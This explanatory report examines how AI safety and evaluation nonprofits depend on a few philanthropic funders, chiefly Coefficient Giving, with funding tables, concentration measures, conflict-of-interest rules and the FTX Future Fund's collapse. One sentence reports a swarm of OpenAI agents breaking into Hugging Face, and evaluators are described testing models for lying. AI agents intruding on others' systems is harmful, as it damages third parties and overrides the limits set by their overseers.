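# The Dependence of AI Safety and Evaluation Nonprofits on a Few Philanthropic Funders

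## Who pays for independent oversight of AI

Oversight nonprofits test AI systems, investigate incidents, or track and report on AI development from outside the companies that build the systems. Most rely on donations. By public estimates, more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of the outside oversight of the AI industry therefore depends on decisions by a few donors and their staff.

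Evaluators are oversight nonprofits that test AI models or review companies' safety claims. Those that test models give them questions or staged scenarios and look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with a bioweapon, or for bad behavior such as lying. Some instead assess a company's safety procedures, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio tested the biology abilities of OpenAI's model Astra before its public release. Companies also call in outsiders after something has gone wrong. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, to analyze the breach. Epoch AI publishes benchmark results and data on AI development. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that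 the evaluation field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. METR, one of the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Almost everyone benefits when an outsider discovers that a model will help with a bioweapon, but nobody can make them all pay for the work. Customers do buy testing, but mostly to learn whether a model is good at their own work. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that evaluations "all lean into that performance-only view of the world". Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, could easily afford to pay, but an evaluator that lives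 on fees from the company it tests has a reason to please it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor would wonder after an unfavorable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluators inside the company, but conceded in September 2026 that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, but these have struggled to keep their staff, as Coefficient Giving's chief executive Alexander Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger concludes that philanthropy should pay for such public goods until governments are ready to regulate. His view is unsurprising, since he runs the largest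 donor, but Anthropic's admission also supports it.

### The main funders

The grant platform Manifund compiles the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives money to AI safety. The figures in the table below are in millions of dollars and come from the 1 November 2026 edition.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna, through Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 |
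| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors; refuses money from major AI companies and their employees | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; in 2026 also Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
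| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | A training organization that passes on grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Individual donors on its platform | 6 | 8 |
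| Transformative AI Fund | Donors to its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, and new ones | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

These figures are estimates, often best guesses from public information. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which also makes grants, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund judges that the double counting does not change the overall picture much.

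The missing nonpublic grants are probably a bigger problem. Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two funds in its public grants database, and the compiler does not know how much the organization gave to AI safety outside that database. The public list omits even its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research group. The table also combines courses, career grants, technical research and policy work in its AI safety totals, and the digest does not separate out the share that goes to oversight nonprofits.

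Coefficient Giving's published totals do not quite match. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and "over $1 billion" for 2026. An earlier job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks), gives the same $1 billion as the total for AI and biosecurity together. The later announcement lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures alone. The $1 billion in the table therefore looks about right for AI, and possibly low. However, it consists of commitments, some of which will pay for work in 2027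 and 2028.

### Two measures of concentration

The top-funder share, the fraction of donated income that comes from the largest funder, is about 72% for 2025 (409 of 566) and about 54% for 2026 (1,000 of 1,852).

The share of the largest funder carries no information about the rest: the other 46% could come from one rival or from a thousand households. The effective number of funders takes everyone into account. It is one divided by the sum of the squared funder shares,

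N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

and it answers the question of how many funders of equal size would produce the same degree of concentration. (Economists who study competition use the same sum of squares for market shares.) In 2025 Coefficient Giving's share of 0.722 contributes 0.522 to the sum, Longview's 0.106 contributes 0.011, and all the others together add less than 0.01. The total is 0.541, and one divided by 0.541 is about 1.8. Eight funders with a figure above zero were thus equivalent to fewer than two equal ones. For 2026 the squares add up to 0.330, which gives about 3.0 from thirteen funders.

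Since the inputs are uncertain, it is worth seeing how far the results move under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Top-funder share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, as in the digest | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2025, with Coefficient Giving's own total of $351M | 69% | 2.0 |
| 2025, with $140M for AI policy added to that total | 76% | 1.7 |
| 2026, as in the digest | 54% | 3.0 |
| 2026, if $150M of Coefficient Giving's billion is for biosecurity | 50% | 3.4 |
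| 2026, with Longview at $354M | 50% | 3.3 |
| 2026, with Moskovitz's $29M in SFF's round moved to Coefficient Giving | 56% | 2.9 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.4 |

The policy team moved the $140 million in 2025, according to the job advertisement. Coefficient Giving's description of its $351 million does not mention policy, and the two sums may overlap. Longview's higher figure follows the method of an earlier edition, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. That edition took the half-year rise in Longview's all-time total, from $89 million to $266 million, and doubled it.

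In every version, Coefficient Giving provides about half of the money or more. Concentration seems to have fallen between the two years because other funders' giving rose from $157 million to $852 million, while Coefficient Giving's more than doubled. But that fall depends on the least certain numbers in the table. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that has since disappeared, and AISTOF's $40 million from private communications. The OpenAI Foundation, whose $250 million is the largest new item, had still not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. Its money is also a questionable form of diversification for anyone who wants to oversee OpenAI. The earlier edition noted that, apart from this foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Anthropic's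 stock market listing may change that, although many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

These numbers describe the field as a whole, not any particular nonprofit. If two donors give $50 million each, and each is the only donor to five organizations, the field has a top-funder share of 50% and an effective number of 2. Yet each organization depends on a single donor, and if one donor leaves, five organizations lose all their funding. In practice, organizations vary in how much they depend on one donor. Berger, whose organization helped to start Redwood Research and gave it $36 million in November 2025, told Smith that the infrastructure Redwood represents "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI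 Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF.

Several funders on a nonprofit's list may be distributing money from the same donor. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round of 2026, and he is among the first funders of Lightcone Commons. A nonprofit with grants from Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons could truthfully report three funders even if part of each grant came from Moskovitz.

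### Agenda, independence and resilience

Dependence on a funder can affect what a nonprofit studies, what it can say, and whether it survives. People often use "independence" to cover all three, but they should be considered separately. A donor who never interferes with a report may still have decided which reports get written, and an organization that is free to publish anything may have only three months of funding left.

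**Agenda** means what gets studied, and what goes unstudied because nobody will pay for it. A funder can shape this without instructing its grantees. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and Muehlhauser describes an increasingly active method in which staff identify a gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help start the project. His examples of gaps include a credible scorecard for AI companies and "additional specialized third-party auditors", so a future evaluator may well begin as its main donor's idea. Few people take part in such a decision. To speed up grantmaking, Coefficient Giving has changed its procedure so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. By Manifund's estimates, about 75 of the roughly 140 people who work on AI safety giving at the thirteen funders are at Coefficient Giving,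 which makes the staff about as concentrated as the money.

Funding gaps can have causes other than a funder's disapproval. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post named METR, Apollo Research and Palisade Research among five groups that could each absorb another $10 million, and asked why they still had room if money was so plentiful. Muehlhauser did not discuss particular groups, but the general reasons he gave were mostly mundane. Some work falls below the funder's bar for value per dollar. Some grantees had received money recently and developed new needs since, and others were waiting because no grantmaker had time to look at them.

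Independence concerns what an organization can say and about whom. Donations only partly protect it from the companies being tested. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. Donors also cannot buy access that a company declines to give. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to test Astra but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

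An evaluator might also find it hard to speak openly about its donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires, their foundations and the movement of staff between evaluators and industry tie most of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, to the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This is a real gap in a standard for independence, because readers cannot take an undisclosed interest into account. Such ties show how pressure could reach evaluators, but establishing whether it ever changed a finding would take evidence about particular reports.

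Funders sometimes act on what grantees say. In October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew a grant recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found contrary to its values. The company that runs SFF's grant process has also said it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. Most people would accept the rule about violence, but the rule about inflaming discussion is harder to apply. A nonprofit with an alarming finding about an AI company would have to guess whether publishing it would break that rule.

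**Resilience** is how much of an organization's work would survive a loss of funding. It depends partly on the organization's runway, which is how long it can operate on its reserves and remaining income, and on the terms of its grants. General support, which funds the organization's work as a whole, lets managers move money to whatever they most need to save, but a grant for one named project does not. Resilience also depends on whether other funders could replace the lost money, which is harder when the grants are large. Coefficient Giving (CG) has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, or more than $35 million a year, which is over half of what SFF expects to give to all its grantees in 2026. It has also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, or about $23 million a year, which is more than Schmidt Sciences expects to spend on AI safety altogether.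 Muehlhauser mentions that some grantees are trying to find other donors, but "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".

The smaller funders' giving is not very steady either. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and part of its remaining money went to start the Transformative AI Fund. SFF's main round in 2026, by contrast, came to more than twice the top of its own estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The Navigation Fund, entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived and that the plan is no longer on the foundation's website.

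## Open Philanthropy: how one funder came to dominate, and its ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy grew out of a project that Good Ventures ran with GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky became Open Philanthropy's executive director. Tuna, who had quit journalism in 2011 to work on the couple's giving, spent a year asking experts where the money should go. Most told her to fund causes she was passionate about, but she ignored them, according to Forbes India. She looked instead for causes that were important, tractable and neglected (few other people worked on them). The last criterion explains a good deal of Open Philanthropy's later dominance, because a couple with billions to give away who choose causes partly because few others fund them will often become the largest donor soon after they arrive, and will remain so unless others follow.

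### From one million dollars to one billion

Open Philanthropy began funding AI work as a smaller donor alongside Elon Musk. In August 2015 it gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had asked researchers for proposals on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Musk was funding a $10 million program, with about $6 million planned for this first call for proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*. Daniel Dewey, who helped the institute run the call, then became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI, Open Philanthropy later reported.

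In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee the organization's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) justifies the size of the grant mainly by this partnership. Staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risks, so they wanted a close relationship with it.

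The board seat's effect is hard to judge. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised its next round of money sooner. Another participant compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those numbers, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough, but a lab that can already pay for 500 draws is almost certain to succeed anyway. The disagreement is therefore about how much other money OpenAI could have raised at the time. Its first backers had in theory promised up to $1 billion.

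In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University*. CSET tracks AI investment, computer chips and government policy. When it had more than 50 full-time staff, CSET announced that a later agreement had added $42 million, bringing its total funds for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. It also thanked other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, but called Open Philanthropy its main funder. The two sums total $97 million, so Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's funds unless the total was well above $100 million.

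Estimates of Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI safety differ by source. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a LessWrong post that draws on Open Philanthropy's public grants database, gives about $46 million for 2023 and $63.6 million for 2024. The 2024 figure is 57% of the post's $111.2 million total for all funders. SFF came second with $13.2 million. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, but that includes security and fieldbuilding (courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field), while the post counts a narrower range of safety work. The 57% is therefore not comparable with the 72% for 2025 in the Manifund figures, and the two do not show a trend.

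Some of the money listed under other funders also came from Open Philanthropy. According to the same post, it supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation set aside for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024. It also provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022.

Coefficient Giving's own series is the only one of these that runs to the present. It shows funding roughly doubling in 2025 and nearly tripling in 2026. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million to this work, about as much as in all of 2025.

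The change of name in November 2025 marked a change in whose money the organization handles. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview by Stanford University's philanthropy center, Tuna said she had always meant its research to serve other donors as well. She said donors other than herself and Moskovitz provided over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the roughly $1 billion the organization gave that year. However, Forbes India names only two funds that this money helped to start, one to fight lead poisoning and the other to promote economic growth, so the new donors had not necessarily made AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

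### Why other funders did not catch up

Open Philanthropy took up AI safety early. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists were interested in the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If that estimate was right, the problem was enormous, but most donors were unwilling to spend millions on something that would quite possibly not happen for decades.

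Tuna told Stanford PACS that her heart was in global health and that she did not at first share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She let them go ahead because she trusted the people who knew most about it. Good Ventures has no staff, so Open Philanthropy's research team could build a large program in a field the donors would probably not have chosen themselves.

A rival funder would have needed a similar team to judge, for example, whether a proposal for testing language models was any good, and until recently few people could do that and also wanted to work at a foundation. New donors have tended to rely on the existing team's advice instead. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). One serious rival, the FTX Future Fund, appeared in 2022 but shut down within the year.

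Grant size also matters, because an organization with dozens of employees cannot easily cover its payroll with small grants. An earlier edition of Manifund's funder digest lists 226 Coefficient Giving grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. SFF's 89 grants averaged about $400,000, and Manifund's own 234 averaged about $26,000.

Open Philanthropy's staff had recognized the danger of dependence by 2017, when they wrote that they were often hesitant to provide too large a share of any organization's funding. They were comfortable on this point with OpenAI, an AI developer, because it had other large sources of revenue, but they conceded that this was "less true of other grantees in this space". The groups that worked only on risk therefore needed Open Philanthropy's money more than OpenAI did.

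### How the funder shapes what gets studied

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants itself: staff choose a problem first, then talk to people who might solve it. In an open application process, applicants bring the ideas and the funder accepts or rejects them. The funder has to read many weak proposals, but it also sees ideas its staff would never have had. A request for proposals lies in between, since staff set the topic but people they don't know can respond.

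| How a grant begins | Who chooses the problem | Who can get in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff look for it | Staff | People whom staff know or find | Most Coefficient Giving grants |
| Request for proposals | Staff | Anyone with a project on the topic | The 2025 call for technical safety research |
| Call for founders | Staff, or a founder with a better idea | Anyone, plus people whom scouts find | Project Tailwind |
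| Open platform | The applicant | Anyone | Manifund |

Staff who already know a field can act quickly. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him 12 days after the first conversation. But a person with an unfamiliar idea and no contacts may never get a first conversation. Such neglect is also hard to measure from outside, because when nobody looks at a project, there is no rejection to count.

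Even an open call for proposals can concentrate a field's work on one subject. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, published on LessWrong in October 2024, sorts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for that year by subject. Of the $28 million granted by then, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), mostly through one call for language model benchmarks. Funding for all other technical safety work fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and the analysis projects under $11 million for 2024.

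The author spent only a few hours on this analysis, classified most grants by their names, and had ten months of data for 2024. A single large grant could also shift any one year's figures. Still, Open Philanthropy's own *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* is consistent with the analysis. It puts spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million, about 15% of the $168 million total for 2024, so evaluations took most of the technical research money but a modest part of the wider budget.

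Evaluators benefited from this, and so did the users of their tools. By the time of that review, the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the new benchmarks. Coefficient Giving cites its support for Cybench, which tests hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, which companies and institutes use in testing for biological risks. A funder's view of which abilities are dangerous can therefore become part of the official tests of a new model. The LessWrong analysis raises a different worry, that evaluations may show exactly when a frightening system has arrived without preventing anyone from building it or getting anyone to act.

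The emphasis changed in 2025, when Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered $40 million for work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. The organization later admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and that it was "playing catch-up". Researchers who study how models work internally therefore saw their largest source of money shrink for two years and then come back, possibly for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. These changes would have mattered less if the field had had several funders of similar size.

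Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, looks for people to start whole organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes grants of $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organization, and $20 million to more than $200 million for scaling one up. Founders submit a proposal, and those with promising ones have a short meeting with the team, which aims to decide quickly. Coefficient Giving clearly hopes to fund future overseers of the AI industry, among other things. The qualifications it seeks include experience in auditing or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and its *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and incident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors.

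Tailwind is more open than the usual method because founders may pitch ideas that are not on the staff's list. It also recruits more actively, using talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. The organization still automatically filters out proposals that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI, such as a plan to test hiring software for discrimination. A funder is entitled to such priorities, but these matter because it provides so much of the money.

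Grantees seem able to disagree with Open Philanthropy and still get money, though the evidence for this comes from examples the funder chose. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers from groups it had funded. One found that language models could help people with little lab training develop new pathogens, while the other, from the think tank RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking on AI risk. Both groups that studied biological risk, however, were answering a question the funder already considered important.

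### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

At the time of the 2017 grant, Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. He shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships on the grant page. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky married Daniela and joined Anthropic in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had written for Open Philanthropy about the danger of AI systems that seek power, also left for Anthropic.

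The financial tie is only to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, and neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. In early 2025 they moved the Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle to direct any large return back into philanthropy and, as Tuna told Forbes India, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025, a little over 2% of the combined value of Moskovitz's personal fortune and Good Ventures' assets, which was then about $21 billion. The estimate predates Anthropic's stock market listing, and the proportion may have changed a lot since.

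The move answers the most obvious objection, that the couple would profit personally from Anthropic's success, but a higher share price would still give them more money to donate. An evaluator that published a finding that badly damaged Anthropic would also slightly reduce its own main donor's budget. This incentive is weak while the stake is 2% of the total, but it would strengthen if the stake grew much faster than the couple's other assets.

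People may soon also move from AI companies to safety organizations. Coefficient Giving believes many employees of frontier AI companies could achieve more by starting their own safety projects, and Tailwind is partly for them. Such founders would know the systems well, but they might also keep shares in a former employer that their new organization is supposed to monitor. Coefficient Giving's answers to prospective founders' questions cover salaries, legal form and timing, but not shares in former employers.

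### What the conflict-of-interest policy covers

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of its internal rules for staff. The strictest duties fall on grant investigators, who investigate and recommend grants. Each keeps a list of relationships that might overlap with their grantmaking: family, romantic partners, close friends, people who support them financially, former employers, mentors and any others that could cause a conflict. They must update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and recommends what to do, which may include telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator withdraw.

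Other rules apply to all staff. They may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list or trade on inside information. They need permission to accept outside payment, and they must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse. The policy also discourages them from joining the boards of grantees, as Karnofsky did at OpenAI, because a board member owes loyalty to the grantee.

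An older version, which Open Philanthropy published before it changed its name, had no section on boards. In that version, the legal team drew up a "material conflicts" list that required the investigator to take certain steps, while in the current text the team "recommends" them. The difference may be only in the wording, since the current text still mentions "required" steps a few lines later.

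The rules suit the most familiar kind of conflict of interest, in which an employee wants to give money to a friend, but they suit the ties to AI companies less well, for several reasons.

- Moskovitz's and Tuna's investments do not come under the summary, which covers "team members" and does not discuss the donors, although Tuna chairs the organization.
- An investigator must list former employers, but the summary does not mention future ones. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic next year might count that among "any other interests", or might not.
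- Anthropic is not the applicant when an evaluator of Anthropic asks for a grant. An investigator whose spouse works at Anthropic has no personal tie to the evaluator, only to the company that the evaluator tests. Whether that goes on the list is a matter of judgment.
- Disclosure goes to colleagues and lawyers, and the summary contains no promise to tell the public. The grant page of 2017 did more than this.

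The full internal rules may address some of these points. But the first remedy, telling the other approvers, offers less protection than it used to, because a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

The 2017 grant to OpenAI comes closest to a documented case of these ties changing a decision. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organizations that best fitted its criteria, a view it based "in large part" on the opinions of its technical advisers. At least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also consulted its advisers about the grant itself, and the grant page mentions no recusal by either man. People with an interest in the outcome may well have influenced it. But both organizations became among the most important in the field, and an adviser with no connection to either might have named the same two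 in 2017.

The published accounts of the stake, the grants and the policy contain no comparable example for Anthropic, in which staff refused a grant or a grantee softened a finding to protect the company. This is weak reassurance, because most of those accounts come from Coefficient Giving or its donors, who would be unlikely to publish such an example. The most likely effect, that a cautious grantee never proposes a critical project, would also be the hardest to see. A real test would compare how grantees treat Anthropic and its competitors, or check whether groups lost funding after criticizing Anthropic. The recent grant to Redwood Research is some evidence that Coefficient Giving does not punish grantees for critical work, since it praised Redwood for helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack. But the company in that case was OpenAI, in which Moskovitz and Tuna own no stake.

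### One large buyer or two

AI safety funding resembles a monopsony, a market with many sellers and a single buyer. The buyer can set the terms because the sellers have no one else to sell to. In AI safety, the sellers are research groups and evaluators, and the terms include what they work on. Coefficient Giving is not the only funder, but many groups have no other donor that could cover most of their budget if it withdrew.

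If Coefficient Giving doubled its funding, the top funder's share would rise from 54% to 70% on the 2026 figures, and the effective number of funders would fall from 3.0 to 2.0. If the same amount of extra money came instead from a new organization with its own staff, the top funder's share would fall to 35% and the effective number would rise to 3.8.

The main argument for the second option is that it limits the harm from a funder's mistakes. A program officer with limited time can misjudge a good evaluator, and if there is only one large funder, that mistake may force the evaluator to close. Suppose a competent funder wrongly refuses a good project 30% of the time. If a second funder has the same error rate and judges independently, both will refuse the project only 9% of the time. A second funder would also help grantees who are never refused. When they depend on one funder, they have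 reason to consider what its staff will think before choosing a project or publishing a criticism, even if the staff never pressure them.

The same arithmetic is also the best argument against having many funders. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two funders and 41% with five. This is a serious worry in AI safety, where some research could speed up the development of dangerous systems. A dominant funder can also make this mistake, and critics of the 2017 OpenAI grant think Open Philanthropy did. Having more funders has more ordinary drawbacks too. They may pay for the same thing twice, and new funders will make worse decisions at first and would probably hire experienced staff away from Coefficient Giving.

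Both calculations assume that the funders judge independently. If the second organization hired people with the same training and contacts as the first one's staff, or followed the first one's recommendations, it would tend to make the same errors, and most of the benefit would disappear.

Coefficient Giving accepts much of this criticism. In its October 2025 article, it acknowledges that it and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of the money, and asks for other donors who can correct its blind spots. It says that AISTOF was already funding technical safety work when Coefficient Giving was still slow to do so. It also says that some good projects, such as certain conservative policy groups, are a poor fit for Good Ventures, and that a group working on European policy benefits from recognizably European donors. It estimates that the grants it can recommend to outside donors are two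 to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

That last claim comes from an appeal to donors, so it warrants some caution. If it is roughly right, though, it also shows the extent of the problem, because opportunities that good would not stay open for long if other large funders were looking for them.

The article also describes a partial remedy. Many of the best grantees want to get only a minority of their income from any single source. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures, so outside donations are worth twice as much to the group. Coefficient Giving has sometimes formally offered such one-to-one matches. Likewise, a group that loses a dollar from another donor must either turn down a dollar from Good Ventures or break its own limit.

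Not every group in the field can follow this rule at once. In 2025, all the other funders in Manifund's digest together gave only 38% as much as Coefficient Giving, and they are still forecast to give less than it in 2026. Unless grantees have other income, such as government contracts or fees, some of them must get more than half of their income from Coefficient Giving.

More donors would ease this constraint, and Coefficient Giving is working to attract them. Berger told Forbes India, "We want to build a resource that's ready for the next set of donors." New donors could protect grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds. But if the new donors follow the same staff's recommendations, an evaluation nonprofit that those staff have turned down will find them no easier to persuade.

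## The FTX Future Fund: the sudden loss of a major funder in 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a second large funder with its own staff for about nine months in 2022. It belonged to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Fortune (2022) reported that at its launch in February, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion in its first year. The money was for improving humanity's long-term prospects, which covered AI safety, pandemic prevention and the growth of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can per dollar.

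### Where the money went

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff chose 25 of them, worth $73 million. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants worth $27 million. The other 168, worth $31 million, came from regranting, in which the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to distribute. Staff checked their choices for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours.

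AI projects got 76 of the grants, worth about $20 million, and regrantors chose 60 of those. Researchers unknown to Open Philanthropy's staff now had many other people who might support their work. But the fund did not publish a list of regrantors, so personal connections still helped.

Fortune reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reports another $50 million that regrantors had promised. The higher total is plausible but less certain, because ChainCatcher is a cryptocurrency news site relaying the fund's own announcement.

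The fund's share of AI safety money is harder to establish. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to AI organizations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic and $30 million was for AI safety. Open Philanthropy made $62 million of technical safety grants in 2022. If the Future Fund contributed $20 million to $30 million, it provided roughly a quarter to a third of the two funders' total. Its share of the whole field's funding was probably smaller, since this comparison leaves out Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants and all funding from SFF.

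Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars in the areas they shared (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). That expectation affected Open Philanthropy's own grants, including one that helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy judged that the purchase no longer met its standard and asked the owner to sell. Berger regrets the damage to the movement's reputation, but he argues that if all of a funder's past grants still look good after expected funding halves, the funder was not spending aggressively enough.

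### The collapse

FTX failed in early November 2022. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter on 10 November, Fortune (2022) reported, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The team wrote that it could no longer process grants and that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

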